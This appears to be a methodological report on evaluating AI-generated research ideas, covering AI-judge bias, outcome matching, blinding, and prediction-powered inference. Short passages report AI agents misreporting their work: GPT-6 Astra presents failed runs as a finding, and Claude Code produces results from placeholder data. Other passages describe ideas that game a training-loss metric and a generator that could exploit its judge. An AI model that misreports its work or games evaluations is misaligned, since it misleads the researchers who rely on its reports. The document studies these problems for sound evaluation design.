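Checking ideas against later publications takes less work than carrying them out, and it shows whether other researchers pursued the same ideas. In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) had Llama 3.3 write 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For 100 of them, the model started from a real paper and could retrieve others published before June 2023. For the rest, it received only a topic name. Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025.

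A small language model turned each idea and each paper's title and abstract into a vector of numbers. A paper counted as a match if its similarity to the idea was at least 0.96 and it was among the 20 most similar. Each paper had an impact score,

impact = 0.6 × citations + 0.4 × venue,

where citations ran from 0 for the least cited paper in the pool to 1 for the most cited, and venue was 1 for a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea received the highest impact score among its matches, or 0 if it had none. Separately, the AI judge Qwen3-32B scored every idea from 1 to 10.

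| Measure | Ideas with retrieval | Ideas without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Share of ideas with a match | 81% | 42% |
| AI judge, overall | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| AI judge, novelty | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| AI judge, impact | 7.87 | 8.17 |
| AI judge, feasibility | 7.68 | 7.09 |

The outcome score was 2.5 times as high for ideas with retrieval as for ideas without it, but the judge's overall scores did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.584). Judged novelty had a rank correlation with the outcome score of −0.29 among ideas with retrieval and −0.14 among ideas without it, and the latter is not statistically significant. Within the retrieval group, the judge's overall score was almost unrelated to outcomes. It was above the median for 17 of the 40 ideas with high outcome scores and for 26 of the other 60, or 43% in both cases.

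The judge's assessments did not match the outcomes, even though the judge and the generator came from different companies. Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be right, but several features of the outcome score could produce similar results.

First, Llama 3.3 may have already read some of the papers it was supposed to predict, because its training data ran to December 2023, six months into the prediction period. Jiang calls this gap a safety margin, but there would be a margin only if the training data ended before June 2023. One of the successful ideas, about controlling image generators, matched IP-Adapter, a paper from August 2023. Both groups of ideas came from the same model, but starting from a related paper may have helped it recall the work that followed.

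The negative correlation with novelty could also arise if the judge's novelty scores were accurate, because an idea unlike anything other researchers are doing is less likely to resemble their later papers. The judge, Qwen3-32B, dates from 2025, so its training data probably included many of the papers used for matching. It might reasonably give a low novelty score to an idea that anticipated a 2024 paper, since the idea would resemble work in its training data.

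Ideas in crowded areas also have an advantage on the outcome score. The median idea with retrieval scored 0.403, which is what a paper at a leading conference gets if its citations add almost nothing. For most ideas, the score therefore depends largely on whether any matching paper appeared at a leading conference, which is more likely when there are more matches. Ideas with retrieval averaged 9.0 matches, and the others averaged 3.3. If each matching paper had a 20% chance of appearing at such a conference, an idea with nine matches would have an 87% chance of at least one appearing there, compared with 49% for an idea with three.

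Specific ideas also have an advantage. The model wrote half of its ideas from real papers and half from a topic name alone, so the first half would naturally sound more like other papers. The difference in match rates, 81% against 42%, accounts for a factor of 1.9 in the 2.5-fold gap. Among ideas with a match, the average scores differed by a factor of only 1.3.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the similarity threshold. Nearly all the similarities lay between 0.91 and 0.98. Ideas generated with retrieval scored 1.1 times as high as the others at a threshold of 0.93, and 3.8 times as high at 0.965. They scored higher at every threshold tested, so the direction of the result is fairly robust. But Jiang chose 0.96 partly because it separated the ideas well, so the resulting figure of 2.5 is a poor measure of how much better one system is.

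### An AI judge that does the matching

*Priced Guidance* avoids some of these problems by measuring how much help a model, the generator, needs to arrive at the main idea of a later paper. The generator asks multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each answer. A second model, the guide, chooses the answers using a summary of the paper. An answer to which the generator gave probability p counts as −log₂ p bits of help, so likelier answers count for less. For example, if the generator gives "computer vision" a probability of 0.30 and the guide chooses it, that answer counts as 1.74 bits. At the end, GPT-5.5 decides whether the generator's idea matches the paper's main idea.

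If a generator always needs K bits of guidance in total to reach an accepted idea, it would produce one without a guide with probability at least 2⁻ᴷ by choosing its own answers at random according to the probabilities it assigned. The best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits, which corresponds to about one chance in 10²¹ of reaching one particular paper. A model can have good ideas without ever reproducing that paper.

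Because of the timing, the generators' memory of the target papers is much less of a concern than in Jiang's study. The 87 target papers appeared between May and September 2026, and the researchers removed any paper that a generator could recall from its title. The cost for a combination of three models did not change significantly with the date of the paper. If memory were helping, the cost should have been lower for the earliest papers.

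Matching is also stricter. Under the main standard, GPT-5.5 accepts an idea only if it has the same central object and defining mechanism as the target, so a shared topic is not enough. In one case, the target was a shared library of skills for AI agents. The generator's proposal passed once it included how the library organizes skills and the relations between them, although it never mentioned the library's name or some of its sources.

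The disadvantage is that the result now depends on AI models at several points. Claude Opus 5 wrote the summaries of the target papers, Claude Fable 5 was the guide, and two of the five generators were also Claude models. GPT-5.5 was not a generator, but two of the generators came from its developer. In one test, replacing the guide with Claude Opus 5 changed the median only from 45.0 to 44.9 bits. This is reassuring about the choice of guide, but it doesn't test a guide from another model family.

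The guide can also preview GPT-5.5's verdicts and go back to an earlier question if a submission fails. Retries are penalized, so the generator cannot keep trying freely until something passes, but the process still searches for text that one judge will accept. The probability limit therefore applies to passing GPT-5.5's check, which may differ from having the same idea. The researchers acknowledge that a generator could exploit the judge, but the most serious problem they saw was vague wording in some proposals.

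The benchmark also does not show whether the target ideas are good. Its papers had ranked first for the day on a popular list run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and papers. Reaching one of these ideas shows that a model can anticipate what researchers will publish and find interesting. The researchers note that this differs from knowing which ideas work.

### How the loop returns through an outcome check

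Even when an idea is carried out, an AI judge may evaluate the experiment's results. In the execution study by Si and colleagues, six AI ideas called for human evaluation, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic evaluation instead. One idea was a method for making a model's answers more culturally appropriate. The plan was for native speakers to rate the answers, but an AI judge did, and a reviewer complained that it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved or merely had features that AI judges score highly. Leaving out all six ideas did not change the study's conclusions. If an AI had also reviewed the finished project, the same bias toward those features could have affected both the experiment's results and its final score.

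AI reviewers already grade the finished papers of some automated research systems, including the AI Scientist. If one model has the idea, runs the experiment and writes the paper, a reviewer based on a related model may miss the same flaws that the first model missed at each stage. In the pilot experiment described by Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra presented its failed runs as an important finding. A reviewer that relied on the written account could easily give the model credit for that finding.

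The choice of model to write the code can also favor one idea generator over another. Si and colleagues found that 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas for the math problem ran when the same model wrote the code, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 did. GPT-5 may have been worse at this kind of coding, since fewer of its own ideas ran too. Still, if each generator codes its own ideas, the comparison measures coding ability as well as idea quality. In MLRC-Bench, an agent based on GPT-4o closed 5.4% of the gap to the top human entry with its own ideas and 3.5% when it received ideas from leading human solutions. Those ideas had already worked for people, so the agent's coding was probably the main obstacle.

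A generator can also exploit a benchmark that involves no AI judge. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. While developing the training-speed problem, Si and colleagues several times found ideas that changed the model so it could see the text it was supposed to predict. This lowers the measured error without producing a better model. In response, they kept the evaluation settings fixed and made the model predict one piece of text at a time in the final test. They also put the math problem's scoring code where the coding model could not change it.

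Using the same test to choose an idea and to report its result brings back the winner's curse. In the math experiment, the search kept the idea with the highest accuracy on a set of validation questions, and the reported 69.4% is that same accuracy. Each idea's score was also its highest accuracy at any point during training. Luck is very unlikely to explain the 21-point rise over the baseline, but it could easily explain the 0.6-point lead over the best student solution. MLRC-Bench does better within each attempt, because it chooses a solution on one set of data and tests it on another. But it then reports the best of eight attempts, which brings back some of the problem.

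### Fields with slow or disputed outcomes

Most of these experiments come from machine learning, where a computer can often score a result within hours. Laboratory work in biology may take months. Even two and a half years, as in Jiang's study, can be too short to tell whether a theory or a new research program was worthwhile. An idea that nobody pursued also scores zero, however good it was.

Faster substitutes for testing an idea may measure something else. AI Idea Bench estimates a proposal's feasibility from the citations of papers related to each step. Zhang and colleagues object that a paper's influence does not show that its method suits the step, or that the steps work together. Similarly, citations show that other researchers took an interest in an idea, which is only weak evidence that it was correct.

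Some ideas in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, can be checked quickly. MLRC-Bench includes a competition to find hidden phrases that make a language model misbehave, and a test can score the answers immediately. Ideas for keeping future, more capable models honest are much harder to check, because those models do not exist yet and researchers may disagree about what would count as success. Jiang's ten topics include alignment, but the outcome score for an alignment idea comes from citations and conference acceptance, which cannot show whether the idea would keep such models honest.

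The execution study and the MLE-Ideator paper both suggest training models to predict results so that researchers need to run fewer experiments. Xu and colleagues' trained selector shows that this can work when thousands of results are available for the same tasks. In a field with few results, such a model would have little training data, and nobody could measure how often it was wrong.

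## Designing an evaluation that does not depend on the generator's judge

The procedure below is for testing or reviewing a claim that one system writes better research ideas than another. It follows an invented example in which the developers of system A say it writes better ideas for catching errors in medical records than an older system, B. They report average scores of 7.9 out of 10 for A and 6.9 for B.

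### Decisions to make before anyone sees the ideas

The first step is to list the models used as generator, selector and judge, along with any that criticized drafts or supplied a training reward. In the example, the same model from developer X generated A's ideas, chose the best of them, and gave the scores behind the reported one-point lead. B's generator and selector run on a model from developer Y. The list shows where to expect bias, though it does not remove any.

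Next, the testers choose the final evaluator, which will average the scores of two AI judges. They pick judges from developers Z and W because neither company supplied a model to A or B. They write down the exact model versions, the prompt, the weight of each criterion, and the rules for ties and failed outputs. They try the prompt on ideas for other research questions and stop changing it before the test begins.

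In a small pilot, Li and Chen gave the judge only the final text, and it treated a proposal's own citations as evidence that the proposal was unoriginal. They now require that the judge have the same access to literature as the systems it judges, and that people judge a subset of the ideas as a check.

Fixing the evaluator in advance stops the testers from choosing, even unintentionally, the prompt that favors one system, but any bias in the chosen judges remains. A reviewer of a finished paper can ask how many prompts the testers tried, and on which ideas.

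### Equal budgets and an unselected control

Both systems then write ideas for the same 200 research questions. Each produces 20 candidates per question, and its own selector picks one.

Two systems that produce the same number of candidates can use very different numbers of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Zhou and colleagues recorded one run of each of eight idea-writing systems on the same task and model. AI Scientist-v2 used about 10,000 tokens and ResearchAgent used about 280,000. Token use can also differ when systems make the same number of model calls. In Li and Chen's pilot, two rival methods wrote 13,000 to 14,000 tokens per run, while the researchers' own method wrote about 5,000 with the same number of calls. Li and Chen then decided to equalize generated tokens instead of calls. The testers of A and B also equalize generated tokens, and they publish the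 number of candidates. If A's developers had a chance to tune their system on practice questions, B's developers should have the same chance.

Giving both selectors the same budget removes the advantage of searching harder, but a selector with larger errors can still produce a more inflated score.

The testers then freeze the selected ideas by saving a dated copy that nobody may edit. Otherwise a developer could rewrite a weak proposal after seeing its score, or drop a question on which the system did badly.

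They also save one idea drawn at random from each pool of 20, before any step that scores or rejects ideas. This unselected control costs almost nothing, because the ideas already exist. A reviewer can often ask for it even after a study has finished. In the example, the two outside judges give these average scores:

| | Random idea | Selected idea | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 6.3 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
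| System B | 6.2 | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| A's lead | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Most of A's lead of 0.5 appears only after selection. The lead of 0.1 among random ideas is too small to separate from chance, because its standard error is also about 0.1 (√2/√200) if scores vary by about one point between ideas on the same question. Drawing five random ideas per question instead of one would make the estimate more precise.

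A's larger gain from selection could mean that its selector is better, that its pool is more varied, or that its selector shares more errors with the outside judges. Having each selector choose from the other system's pool would help separate the first two explanations. Testing the third requires experts to score some of the random ideas as well as the selected ones. The 2024 study by Si and colleagues had no such random set.

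### Scores from several model families

The testers also have judges from X and Y score the selected ideas, and publish every judge's average for every system.

| Judge's developer | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (supplies A's model) | 7.6 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Y (supplies B's model) | 6.9 | 6.8 | 0.1 |
| Z | 7.3 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| W | 7.1 | 6.7 | 0.4 |

A paper that used only judge X would report a lead of 0.9, while one that used only judge Y would report 0.1. The two-by-two contrast is 0.8, which suggests family preference, though different standards could also produce it. The lead averages 0.50 across the outside judges.

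Each judge should see the ideas without being told which system produced them. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) describes a protocol that others can copy. The study gave the ideas from four systems neutral file names and shuffled the labels separately for each of 100 starting topics. Fresh instances of the judge then ranked the ideas in three rounds, with a new shuffle each time. This removes clues from labels, averages out the effects of order, and reduces run-to-run noise, but it does not remove the judge's stable preferences.

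Adding judges from other families reduces the effect of individual models' quirks but not of the preferences the models share. Five of Kohli's nine judges supplied about 90% of the independent information that all nine did. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong when unanimous. The best single judge also matched or beat the majority vote. Four judges are therefore enough for the example, but their verdict could still be wrong even if it were unanimous.

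Adding weak judges to a panel of strong ones can make the panel more independent without making it more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six leading commercial ones, which raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of three commercial judges.

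The statistical test should count each pair of ideas once, however many judges score it. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 answer pairs, each with votes from ten judges. On one type of question, treating the 1,000 votes as separate observations gave a significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair was counted once. The example therefore has 200 observations, one per pair, even with four judges.

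### A blind sample for experts

Experts then score a random 40 of the 200 pairs of selected ideas. One expert scores both ideas in each pair, in random order and without knowing their source. The experts do all the scoring within a few days, because their ratings of the same idea can change over a few weeks.

The sample has to be random. If the testers sent the experts only the pairs on which the AI judges disagreed, or only A's highest-scoring ideas, the experts' scores would not represent the other 160 pairs. Testers can include more of the disputed pairs if they record each pair's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

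Before the experts see the ideas, a model from outside the four families rewrites all of them in a common style. The testers give the AI judges the same rewritten versions, because presentation can strongly affect their scores too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured style biases of 0.10 to 0.76 in five models, while bias from the order of the answers was at most 0.04.

Using another model to rewrite the ideas may add missing details to a vague proposal or remove an important qualification. A person should compare some of the rewritten ideas with the originals, and the experts should guess the source of each idea after scoring it. If they guess well, the blinding was incomplete.

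Correcting for length can make a judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) gives an example in which humans tended to score longer machine-written summaries higher, and adjusting for length reduced success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. Similarly, one research proposal may be longer than another because it includes a control experiment that the other lacks.

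Expert scoring removes errors that only AI judges make, but not errors that experts also make, such as being impressed by a confident proposal for a method that will not work.

### Correcting AI scores with expert scores

The experts have scored 40 pairs and the AI judges 200. A method called prediction-powered inference combines the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many predictions from a model and a few trusted measurements. For the average difference between two systems, it takes the form

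corrected gain = average AI-judged gain − average of (AI-judged gain − expert gain).

The first average covers all the pairs, and the second covers only those the experts scored. In the example, the gain is 0.50 by the AI judges' scores. On the 40 pairs that both scored, the experts' gain is 0.35 lower on average, so the corrected gain is 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15.

The size of the correction varies from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The 95% interval is therefore

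0.15 ± 1.96 × 1.2/√40,

or about −0.22 to 0.52. This ignores chance variation in the judged average. If the judged gain has a standard deviation of 1.0 across pairs, including it widens the interval to about −0.25 to 0.55. Either way the interval includes zero, so the test has not established that A's ideas are better. It has not established that the two systems are equal either.

The method makes no assumption about how accurate the AI judges are, but it requires the expert-scored pairs to represent the rest and the judges to be independent of the expert scores used for the correction. If the testers rewrote the judges' prompt to match the experts on these 40 pairs, the judges would look more accurate on them than on the rest, and the correction would probably be too small. The result estimates what the experts would have said about all the pairs, which may differ from how the ideas would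 perform.

AI scores do not always add much to the expert scores. If the experts' gains also have a standard deviation of 1.2, the earlier figures imply a correlation of about 0.42 between the judged and expert gains. The experts' 40 scores alone would then give an interval of ±0.37, the same width as the corrected interval.

*PPI++* (2023) improves the method by giving the AI scores less weight when they are less informative. With a weight of λ, the estimate is

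average expert gain + λ × (average AI-judged gain on the other pairs − average AI-judged gain on the expert-scored pairs).

A weight of 0 uses only the experts, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the AI scores are biased. The best weight in the example is 0.4, which narrows the interval only from ±0.37 to ±0.35. The AI scores on the other 160 pairs narrow the interval about as much as six or seven more expert-scored pairs would.

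Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between the judge's scores and the trusted ones. Even with unlimited AI scores, each expert score is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) expert scores used without the judge. This limit is about 1.2 at a correlation of 0.42, and reaching 2 requires a correlation of 0.71. In their experiments on general benchmarks, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

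High agreement with experts is a poor substitute for this calculation. Suppose experts prefer A's idea in half of all pairs and a judge agrees with them 85% of the time. If all the judge's mistakes favor A, A's measured win rate will be 65%. Dorner and colleagues prove that agreement alone cannot rule out a bias of this size.

Researchers have since applied these corrections specifically to AI judges. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses a small set of human labels to correct scores for ranked lists of documents, with tests on a public benchmark and a live product experiment. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare several corrections for win rates. One comes from medical testing and works backward from the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge picks A in 75% of the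 pairs where experts prefer A, and picks B in 55% of those where experts prefer B. If it picks A in 62% of all pairs, the estimated expert win rate is

(0.62 + 0.55 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.55 − 1) = 57%.

The divisor is only 0.30, so a three-point error in the 62% becomes a ten-point error in the result. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this method in large samples, and that for yes-or-no verdicts no correction can be more precise than prediction-powered inference with a well-chosen weight.

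### How many expert comparisons to collect

The testers should choose the number of expert comparisons before collecting them. The table shows how many comparisons they need, without AI scores, for an 80% chance of distinguishing a given expert win rate from 50% at the usual 5% significance level.

| Expert win rate for A | Independent comparisons |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
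| 70% | 47 |

Disagreement among experts makes large win rates unlikely. Suppose A's idea is better in 70% of pairs, but an expert picks the better idea only 68.4% of the time, the rate estimated earlier from Ideation Arena. A's expected win rate is then about 57%, and the test needs about 360 comparisons rather than the 47 that would be enough if experts always picked the better idea.

Two experts' verdicts on the same pair can be nearly independent when experts disagree often. If two experts agree 56.8% of the time and there are no ties, 194 verdicts on 97 pairs carry about as much information as 171 independent ones. Using more research questions is still better, because a result from a few questions may not apply to others.

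For average scores, the number of expert-scored pairs needed depends on the standard deviation of the correction. With the example's standard deviation of 1.2, detecting a true gain of 0.30 with 80% probability takes about 126 pairs, and detecting a gain of 0.15 takes about 500. These figures again ignore variation in the judged average. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives fuller formulas, which reduce to the ordinary ones when the model's predictions are uninformative. It also warns that treating predictions as trusted labels overstates a planned study's power.

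### Carrying out a subset

Finally, the testers carry out a random subset of the selected ideas from each system. The people doing the work do not know which system wrote which idea. If the ideas are methods for finding errors in medical records, for example, they might insert known errors into a set of records and count how many each method finds.

An experiment can show that a persuasive proposal does not work, which expert scoring cannot do. But its result also depends on the implementers' skill, the chosen measure, and how soon success would show.

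Someone should inspect the code and data as well as the written report, especially if an AI agent did the work. Zhang and colleagues' survey of evaluation methods describes AstaBench, a suite of research tasks for AI agents. In 16% of its checks, the agent's paper seemed to meet a requirement but the code or other files contradicted the paper. On another benchmark, MLR-Bench, researchers found that the agent Claude Code produced unverified results from synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten tasks.

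A small sample limits what this step can establish. Testers would need about 39 ideas per system to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 50% from one of 20%. At roughly $2,900 per idea, the cost in the execution study by Si and colleagues, testing two systems would cost about $226,000. Testing ten ideas per system would cost $58,000 and could reveal a common flaw, but would probably not show which system is better. Much larger samples are affordable where a computer can run the experiments automatically, as in some machine-learning tasks.

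### Matching the check to the claim

Few claims need every step.

| Claim | Check that could support it |
|---|---|
| The judge sorts a long list usefully | People score random samples of the kept and discarded ideas |
| System A's ideas are better than system B's | Equal budgets, a fixed outside evaluator, random draws, and enough blind expert comparisons |
| AI ideas are as good as experts' ideas | Blind experts, with the largest acceptable difference set in advance |
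| The ideas advance research | Experiments, then replication or use by other researchers |

When a judge is used to sort ideas, the ones it discards matter as much as the ones it keeps. Suppose a judge keeps 20 ideas out of 200, and people find ten of the 20 worth pursuing. They also read 20 of the discarded ideas and find two worth pursuing. The shortlist is much better than the discarded ideas, but the judge has probably thrown away about 18 good ones. That may be acceptable if the laboratory can test only five ideas. Reviewing the 40 ideas once each would cost $1,000 at Si and colleagues' rate of $25 per review.

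System A can beat system B because it has a better selector, even if its model does not write better ideas. Experts should score the ideas each system selects to test whether A's full system produces better ideas, and a random sample of each model's ideas to test whether A's model writes better ones.

To claim that AI ideas match those of experts, researchers should decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Failing to find a difference is not enough. With a margin of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 1.2, this requires about 137 expert-scored pairs, even if the two groups are truly equal. An AI judge alone is particularly unsuitable for this test because any preference for AI text would raise only the AI ideas' scores.

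AI scoring costs much less than expert scoring. At the Oak Ridge price of $0.0046 per comparison, four judges could compare all 200 pairs in both orders for about $7. Expert scoring would cost about $2,000 for 40 pairs and about $9,700 for 194 comparisons. In the example, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the small number of expert scores, so buying a few hundred more AI scores would do little to reduce it.

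An AI judge alone is enough when its errors do little harm and a later step will catch them. A laboratory can use one to decide which ideas its scientists read first, and a developer can use one to notice that a new version of a generator has started producing repetitive ideas. An AI judge can also be enough for properties with a fairly definite answer, such as whether a proposal exceeds its computing budget, once people have checked the judge on that property.

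Past expert checks can sometimes justify relying on the judges when the claimed gain is larger. The corrections in the example put the judges' bias toward A at 0.35, with an upper limit of about 0.72. A bias of that size could not explain a judged gain of two points in another test of A and B on similar questions. But if the developers had trained A on the judges' scores in the meantime, the old correction would no longer apply, and they would need new expert scores.
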